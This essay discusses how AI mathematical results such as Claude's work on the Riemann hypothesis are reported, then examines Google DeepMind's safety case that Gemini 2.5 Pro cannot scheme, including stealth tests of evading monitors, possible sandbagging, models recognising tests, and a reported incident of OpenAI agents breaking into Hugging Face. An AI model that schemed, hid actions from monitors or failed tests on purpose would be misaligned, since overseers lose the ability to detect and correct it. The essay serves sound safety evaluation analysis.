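Anthropic had already tried something close to this experiment. *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (August 10, 2026) describes how Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, told an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself. His messages were mostly encouragement, such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself".

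Claude proved that at least 67.2 percent of the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on the critical line, up from the previous best of 41.6 percent. It did not prove the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all of them do. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than it had been a week earlier. The hypothesis was proved three months later.

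Claude failed in August while working with someone who offered encouragement, and had succeeded by November while working with a number theorist. The number theorist probably made a large difference, but the second attempt also lasted much longer, drew on new results from October and may have used a better version of Claude. With only one attempt of each kind, nobody can separate these causes. Claude's 650 dead ends in August were weak evidence that it could not help to prove the hypothesis, since it had helped to prove it by November.

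The August report is also a good example of how to report a success. Anthropic gives the total output (31 million tokens) and says what the copies did. Two developed the key ideas, 13 contributed ideas to those two, and 30 tried to come up with new ideas but failed. The rest checked the arguments or helped write the paper. This shows that most of the effort was unsuccessful. Alpöge's release can't show this for November, because it consisted of the Lean code, which records only the argument that worked, and a four-page letter, which is too short to cover months of prompts and failed attempts.

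### How many problems the models didn't solve

Unreported failures matter most for claims about what a model will do next. A company that tries its model on 100 famous problems, with a 1 percent chance of solving each, will probably have a correct proof to announce, but the model will still very likely fail on the next one.

OpenAI's October release is a rare case where outsiders know the number of attempts. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI posed about 4,000 open problems to its model and published 722 papers on 372 of them, or 9 percent. OpenAI counts 63 percent of the 372 as full solutions, which is about 6 percent of the problems posed. An earlier announcement had given a rate of 45 percent.

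Solving 6% of 4,000 open research problems is an impressive result, and it easily refutes the claim that the model cannot do original mathematics. But the model left 94% of the problems unsolved, so it cannot be relied on to solve any given one. Someone who saw only the solved problems could not tell how often it fails.

These successes are better evidence than Alpöge's on one point, because they involved much less human help. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises a Quanta article that contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance with OpenAI's results, most of which came from a single prompt. But a single prompt can contain a great deal of mathematics, and Leech and colleagues found that OpenAI had published the prompts for only ten of the proofs.

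Traders seem to have read a lot into the November proof. Mowshowitz quotes a report that prediction markets raised the chance of P versus NP, the central open problem of computer science, being solved before 2028 from 5 percent to more than 50 percent in about a week, which multiplies the odds by at least 19. He calls this an overreaction, though he thinks 5 percent was too low. I agree that the increase was too large for one result. For the November proof, Alpöge started from a toy version of the problem in which the main ideas already worked, and nobody has announced anything similar for P versus NP.

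### Mossel's rules for reporting

Elchanan Mossel had raised several of these problems at the start of the year in *The Refutability Gap* (2026). The paper argues that claims about the reasoning of language models often fail Popper's test, because outsiders lack the information they would need to refute them. Outsiders can't check whether a discovery is new because companies keep their training data private, and they can't repeat the experiment because companies update their models. Companies seldom publish the conversation, so readers can't tell whether the scientist supplied the crucial idea. They also leave out failed attempts and any comparison with what the same people could have done without AI, which can make the model look better than it is.

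Popper's test may be the wrong name for this, because Popper's test concerns only a claim's logical form. "Claude found the key step without help" is refutable in form, because a transcript in which Alpöge supplies the step would refute it. If nobody publishes the transcript, the claim is untested but not unscientific. Mossel's practical complaint still applies.

Mossel would accept a discovery attributed to AI as scientifically valid only if four things were public:

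- the code used to train the model
- the training data, in searchable form
- the model's architecture and weights, the numbers it learned in training
- the full log of prompts and responses that led to the discovery

None of these rules is necessary for the Riemann hypothesis itself, because the theorem would be just as true however Alpöge had obtained the code. The rules matter when the claim is about Claude.

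The log matters most because it is the only item that could show who had which idea. Searchable training data would add little here, because a correct proof of the most famous problem in mathematics is unlikely to have gone unnoticed on the web. The code and weights would let other people rerun the model on new problems, which they would need to do to estimate its reliability. Access through a paid service would be nearly as good, provided the company kept that version running.

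The four rules don't address Mossel's own last complaint. A log of the exchanges "that led to the discovery" can omit every unsuccessful session, and none of the rules requires a comparison without AI. A fifth rule could require developers to list the problems they tried and the attempts they made. This would be far easier than publishing a model's weights, and probably more useful for predicting what the model can do.

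A comparison without AI is harder to arrange, but the Riemann hypothesis provides a rough one. Mathematicians worked on it for 167 years without proving it. Hours after Alpöge's release, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a rival draft by Alessandro Masullo that was "all human, with no AI" (*Hurried Announcement*, 2026). The mathematician Brian Conrad had been examining the draft for months and thought it looked good so far. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours, and according to Mowshowitz, Masullo regards it as far from ready.

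If Masullo repairs the draft, the proof will show that a person could prove the hypothesis without AI at about the same time. That would weaken the case that AI was necessary, much as the five participants who finished without chatbots did in the laboratory trial. It would not affect the claim that Claude contributed to a proof.

### The Erdős problems that already had answers

Mossel's demand for searchable training data looks much more reasonable for obscure problems. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks which are still open. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. Bloom replied that GPT-5 had found papers that already contained the solutions. His site had listed the problems as open only because he didn't know of any solutions. Weil deleted the announcement.

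The mistake was assuming that nobody had solved the problems before. The answers were correct, so better scoring would not have prevented it. Lean wouldn't have caught it either, because its kernel accepts a correct proof whether it is new or from an old journal. The episode did refute a more modest claim, that GPT-5 couldn't find solutions in the literature that a specialist had missed. This ability is useful, and OpenAI's announcement might have been better received if it had been about that instead.

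AI has since produced new results on such problems. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had resolved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Williams describes this as the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem. Specialists had worked on the question since the 1940s, so they would very likely have known of an earlier solution.

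For less famous results, someone has to search the literature to find out whether they are new. During the August attempt on the Riemann hypothesis, Claude's copies downloaded 54 papers to check that nobody had already published their finding about the zeros. Anthropic then asked two outside experts to examine the paper before announcing it.

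## What one success does to Google DeepMind's argument that a model cannot scheme

In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an argument that the company's model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not do severe harm by scheming, that is, by secretly pursuing goals its developers do not share. The argument relies partly on tests that the model failed. If the model had passed one of them, DeepMind would have had to decide how much of the argument still held.

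Google DeepMind's argument is a safety case, which *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines as a documented, structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. Engineers wrote safety cases for aircraft and nuclear plants long before anyone wrote them for AI. In an inability argument, the developer claims that a system is safe because it lacks a capability it would need to cause the harm. A developer can argue instead that safeguards would stop the harm, or that the model would not attempt it.

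A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim in a safety case or the step that leads to it. Some defeaters rebut a claim by giving a reason to think it is false. Others only undercut it by removing support. Suppose a witness says a shop was closed on Sunday. A till receipt from that Sunday rebuts the claim. Learning that the witness was abroad that day only undercuts it, because the shop may still have been closed.

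### DeepMind's argument

Outside experts analysed the argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). In outline, it runs:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks that level of stealth, or it lacks basic situational awareness.
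3. So Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm, even if it were misaligned.

A misaligned model has goals its developers did not intend. Stealth is the ability to act without overseers noticing. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as how people oversee it, and its ability to use that knowledge and look for more. The argument covers only use of the model inside the company.

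For line 1, DeepMind cites other researchers' work and draws an analogy with employees. It argues that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. For line 2, it relies on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. The stealth tests include covering up a forbidden action and getting past an automated monitor. In nine of the eleven awareness tests, the model has to infer that finishing a job requires changing a configuration file.

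Because line 2 contains an "or", a success on one kind of test cannot overturn the conclusion. Even if Gemini were extremely stealthy, line 3 would still follow as long as the model lacked situational awareness.

The reviewers think this weakens the argument, because they doubt that harm requires both situational awareness and stealth. A model without situational awareness might find the facts it needs in its prompt, and a model without stealth might persuade staff to relax their oversight. They recommend that DeepMind argue that the model lacks both abilities. One reliable success on tests of either ability would then refute the argument, but failure on both would be stronger evidence that the model cannot scheme.

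### When a failed test shows inability

The tests are proxy tasks, which stand in for something evaluators can't safely try. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, point out that failing a proxy task supports a claim of inability only if success at the proxy is necessary for the dangerous task. Let D mean that a model can do the dangerous task and P that it can do the proxy. The safety case needs

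D → P,

from which it follows that a model that can't do the proxy can't do the dangerous task either.

Someone who can't lift 20 kilograms can't lift 100, but lifting 20 doesn't show that a person can lift 100. That would require the converse, P → D. A good proxy for an inability argument is easier than the real task, so passing it proves little about danger. This reverses the evaluators' asymmetry, because inability at the proxy does establish inability at the real task. Evaluators still face their old difficulty with the proxy, though, since they have to show that a model that failed it can't do it.

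Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify the assumption for misuse by people, if evaluators understand the possible attacks as well as the attackers do. They see no clear way to justify it for AI systems acting on their own, which might cause harm without the proxy skill by using a method no human would.

In DeepMind's situational awareness tests, a model might fail to change the configuration file because it gives up early or uses tools badly, yet still know a good deal about how people are watching it. In real use, the software around the model may also supply facts through prompts or stored memory. A model can therefore probably have situational awareness without passing these tests, so failure is weaker evidence that the model lacks this awareness than it seems.

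### What one passed test would change

If Gemini passes some of the awareness tests, the effect on the safety case depends on how reliably it passes and how much of situational awareness the tests cover.

| What the model does | "It lacks basic situational awareness" | The safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Passes one configuration task once | Slightly less likely | Almost unchanged |
| Passes the configuration tasks reliably | Undercut, because DeepMind can no longer cite those failures | Has less support |
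| Reliably passes varied tasks that cover knowing, using and seeking facts about its situation | Rebutted | Depends entirely on the lack of stealth |
| Does that and also matches skilled humans on varied tests of stealth | Rebutted | Fails, because line 2 is false |

Even the result in the last row would not show that Gemini could cause severe harm. It would remove DeepMind's reason for thinking Gemini could not, but the model might lack some other necessary skill, or overseers might still catch it. Short of an actual disaster, probably no single test could refute line 3 itself.

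The reviewers note that DeepMind's diagram says the model "could not" cause severe harm, while the summary of its paper says "almost certainly incapable". A success that contradicts the first claim may only lower confidence in the second.

Models have already succeeded at some of DeepMind's stealth tests, and the reviewers count two of the five tests as weak evidence against its claim about stealth. In one of the two, current models swayed people's decisions without detection 35 to 56 percent of the time. The reviewers think this test measures persuasion more than stealth. If they are right, the successes don't rebut the claim, but failures on the test would not have supported it either.

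The newer paper *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that Gemini models misbehaved in about 2 to 3 percent of simulated scenarios, and that Gemini 3 models produced notably more scheming-related reasoning than Gemini 2.5. Those findings mostly concern what the models tend to do. More relevant here, the models sometimes correctly recognised that a scenario was a test, which is a form of situational awareness that the configuration tasks barely test. This casts doubt on any attempt to reuse line 2 for newer models, though occasionally recognising a test does not show that a model could use that knowledge to do harm.

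### The outside review

Six people worked on the review for about a day a week over three months. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified its main claim beforehand and had a chance to comment on a draft. Each reviewer first read the safety case alone, so that the others' opinions wouldn't influence their initial list of doubts. The team then mapped ways the model could cause harm, looked for reasons to doubt each step of the argument, and weighed the test results. They set out to show that the model was not safe to deploy, to counter the developer's natural bias.

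The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or meant it only as research. They judged it by the standard for deployment decisions, which is harsh for a research paper but fair if someone might rely on the paper to justify a release.

Some of the reviewers' most effective objections don't depend on testing Gemini. Line 1 relies on the universal claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so the reviewers looked for a counterexample, as Popper recommended. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without anyone needing stealth, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in Britain alone.

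Whether this refutes the claim depends on what counts as severe, which DeepMind's paper doesn't define. The reviewers set their own threshold at a loss of more than $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties. The CrowdStrike outage meets that threshold, but their other main example, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012, cost about $460 million and falls short.

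Both events were also accidents, while DeepMind's reasoning is about deliberate, covert harm. DeepMind could narrow the claim to sabotage, and neither accident would then refute it. The Société Générale case, which the reviewers mention briefly, is more damaging to the narrower claim. A trader at that French bank deliberately hid enormous bets from his employer, which lost billions of euros in 2008. The reviewers don't regard this as stealth at the highest human level, though a defender of DeepMind might.

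### The counter-case on evaluations

The reviewers also wrote three counter-cases, structured arguments that the safety case does not justify its conclusion. One of them attacks the use of evaluations. It makes six objections, any one of which would be enough if it were strong enough:

- The model may have failed on purpose.
- The eleven awareness tests amount to about three distinct ones.
- Only two of the five stealth tests give meaningful support to DeepMind's claim.
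- Testing from the outside cannot provide the confidence that such severe harms demand.
- The tests record actions, so they can't distinguish a model that is unaware from one that is aware and does nothing about it.
- DeepMind never argues that behavioural tests are enough without other kinds of evidence, such as formal analysis or operating experience.

The objection that the awareness tests are narrow is the easiest to verify, because anyone can read the task descriptions. It is also serious, because the tests pose nearly the same problem, so failures on them are far from independent.

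The objection about deliberate failure is harder to assess. A model aware enough to recognise a test can also fail it on purpose, so the tests are least reliable for the models that worry DeepMind. But the reviewers also list the lack of "a proof" that Gemini was not holding back as a gap in the case, and no evaluator could supply one. It would be more reasonable to ask for results that should differ if the model were holding back, such as its scores after fine-tuning on similar tasks.

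The reviewers observe that engineers typically have to show failure probabilities of around one in a billion for systems that can cause severe harm. By the earlier arithmetic for clean test runs, showing this through outside testing alone would take about three billion independent trials without a failure, which is too many for testing to be the only evidence.

Overall, the reviewers find that the results moderately support the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't reliably do the tasks in these tests, and only weakly support the claim that it lacks the abilities that would matter in real use. They declined to quantify this support because their estimates would have been too subjective and the tests overlap too much.

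### What the reviewers want developers to publish

Several recommendations would settle in advance what a success means. The reviewers ask developers to state what evidence would weaken or overturn the conclusion, how they chose the pass marks, and why success or failure on a proxy task is evidence about real use. They also ask developers to specify whether a claim covers the model alone or the model with its tools, memory and monitors. They would like trusted outsiders to run the tests themselves.

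A safety case should also have an expiry date. DeepMind expected its argument to hold for immediate successors of the tested models within four months. The reviewers worry that developers are meanwhile trying to improve planning and awareness of context, which make a model more useful but also help it scheme.

Barnett and Thiergart go further and want regulators to make developers publish the assumptions behind an evaluation, with a justification for each that outside experts can check. If the justifications are inadequate, they think development should stop. They also say developers cannot currently justify several of the assumptions for autonomous systems, so the rule would probably halt a lot of work even if no model had passed a test for a dangerous capability.

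### Relying on safeguards instead

In August 2026, Stephen Barrett and Robin Bloomfield, who had both worked on the review, published a reworking of the argument with new colleagues, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). It concerns a fictional company, RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people. RobotCorp wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software, and its safety team tries to reuse DeepMind's safety case.

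DeepMind's attempt to show that a model cannot scheme largely fails because it assumes oversight inside Google, which a customer does not receive with the model. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the argument is about control rather than inability, since it relies on people catching a model that isn't stealthy enough.

Their new safety case is meant to show that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss above $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty. The case allots a quarter of this allowance, or 1 in 40,000, to scheming. It keeps DeepMind's inability argument, though the authors expect to delete that argument from the next version. It also adds physical limits on the robots that software cannot override, and checks on all code before it enters the product.

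A success on a stealth test would barely weaken the new parts of the argument. The code checks are supposed to work against an adversary that writes code at least as well as RobotCorp's best reviewer and has read the whole codebase, so finding that Gemini is that good would only confirm what the argument already assumes.

Only successes against the safeguards matter now. RobotCorp would plant harmful changes in its code and measure what share the checks catch. One missed change wouldn't refute a claim that they catch 99 percent. But the case depends on the tools having different blind spots, and a change that got past several of them for the same reason would undermine that assumption. RobotCorp could learn more from one such success, if it understood it well, than from a long run of failures.

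Nobody has gathered evidence for the new safeguards yet, and the authors don't explain how they arrived at 1 in 10,000. For now, the argument is a plan for a safety case, so they changed the decision it informs from whether to deploy the agent to whether to fund more work on the safeguards.

They also predict that inability arguments will stop working for the most capable systems. They cite the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and displayed both stealth and situational awareness. The incident refutes the claim that no AI system has these abilities to any serious degree. It is only indirect evidence about Gemini 2.5, an older model from another company, but it is a good reason not to base the next safety case on a model lacking these abilities.

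### Acting before anything is refuted

A developer doesn't need to refute an inability claim before acting on a success. This is the strongest defence of the evaluators' practice, and it depends on how much harm being wrong would do.

Kaur derives the rule. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model costs L times as much as restricting a safe one needlessly. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, releasing it costs p × L on average and restricting it costs 1 − p. Restricting is therefore cheaper when

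p / (1 − p) > 1/L.

In words, the developer should restrict the model once the odds of danger exceed 1/L.

If L is 100, the limit is odds of 0.01. Before testing, the developer puts the odds that the model is dangerous at 0.005, or 1 to 200, and would release it. The model then passes a test that dangerous models pass five times as often as safe ones. The odds rise to 0.025, a probability of about 2.4 percent. Releasing the model now has an expected loss of 2.44, against 0.98 for restricting it, so the developer should restrict it even though it is very probably safe.

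This reasoning doesn't depend on the doubtful step from "the model did it" to "the model can do it reliably". A success that moves the odds across the limit is enough, even if it proves nothing.

With these figures, however, the success changes the decision only if the odds beforehand were between 0.002 and 0.01. If they were lower, the model stays under the limit even after the success, and if they were higher, the developer should have restricted the model before running any test. Someone who thinks a missed danger is 1,000 times as bad as a needless restriction has a limit of 0.001, and would restrict this model before any test, at its starting odds of 0.005.

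For such a person, the failures matter more than the successes, because only failures can justify a release, and it may take a great many of them. For a regulator who starts from even odds with L at 100, Kaur calculates that a clean benchmark would need 915 prompts if the riskier model gave harmful answers 1 percent of the time, and 92,097 if it did so 0.01 percent of the time.

### The cost of false alarms

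At odds of 0.025, a developer who follows the rule restricts about 40 safe models for every dangerous one. If L is 100, the rule is worth following, because 40 needless restrictions do less harm than one missed danger. If L is 30, it is not. The decision therefore depends on L, which is hard to estimate, and a developer can easily adjust it to suit their preferences.

The harm from a restriction includes the loss of whatever good the model would have done. For example, restricting a model that finds security flaws also slows down the people trying to repair them. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their RobotCorp case. They did not compare the cost of the safeguards with the expected productivity gain, or work out what would happen if repeated false alarms kept stopping the system. Without those figures, RobotCorp cannot calculate L.

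False alarms become more likely as evaluators run more tests. Suppose that safe models pass each test 5 percent of the time and dangerous ones 25 percent of the time, which gives the ratio of 5 used above. If evaluators run 20 independent tests and restrict a model after any pass, they will restrict 64 percent of safe models. A developer who counts all the results would not restrict a model with one pass and 19 failures, because those results lower the odds of danger by a factor of about 18, from 0.005 to roughly 0.0003.

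Frequent false alarms also do harm that the simple rule doesn't account for. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case list alert fatigue among the predictable ways human oversight fails. Staff who have seen 40 false alarms may not examine the next alarm carefully.

These points are consistent with the rule, which already accounts for the harm of needless restriction, but developers have to apply it to the whole set of results. They also have options between release and restriction. In the example with a single test, a developer could briefly delay the release and try the model on new tasks of the same kind. Four failures in a row would bring the odds back to just below 0.01. If a short delay does little harm, this is usually better than ignoring the success or permanently restricting the model.

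### Developers' warning thresholds

Most leading developers have rules for making decisions based on test results. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that most published policies describe dangerous levels of capability and compare them with evaluation results.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework describes "early warning evaluations", each with an alert threshold meant to flag a model as it approaches a critical capability level. The margin between the threshold and the critical level covers the time between tests. If a model stays below the threshold, DeepMind assumes that models it develops before the next round of testing won't reach the critical level either. A success at an early warning test can therefore justify precautions without showing that the model is dangerous.

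In April 2026, Google DeepMind added tracked capability levels to its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), including one for stealth and situational awareness. In its safety case, the company had asserted that the model lacked these two abilities, which it now monitors.

Anthropic's policy, as METR quotes it, pairs capability thresholds with required safeguards. In May 2025, Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the relevant threshold, but it could no longer rule this out, so it applied stricter protections against weapons misuse. In July 2025, OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology and switched on the matching safeguards, while saying that it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

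The two 2025 decisions treated inability as the claim that needed proof. Neither company waited for the full danger to be demonstrated, and a single success would have mattered mainly as one more reason the company could not rule the danger out. DeepMind's alert thresholds, by contrast, require a model to do well enough on a test, so no alert occurs if the tests are too narrow or the model holds back.

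DeepMind still largely decides how much one success counts under its rules. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, welcomes the tracked levels but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgment with little external accountability.
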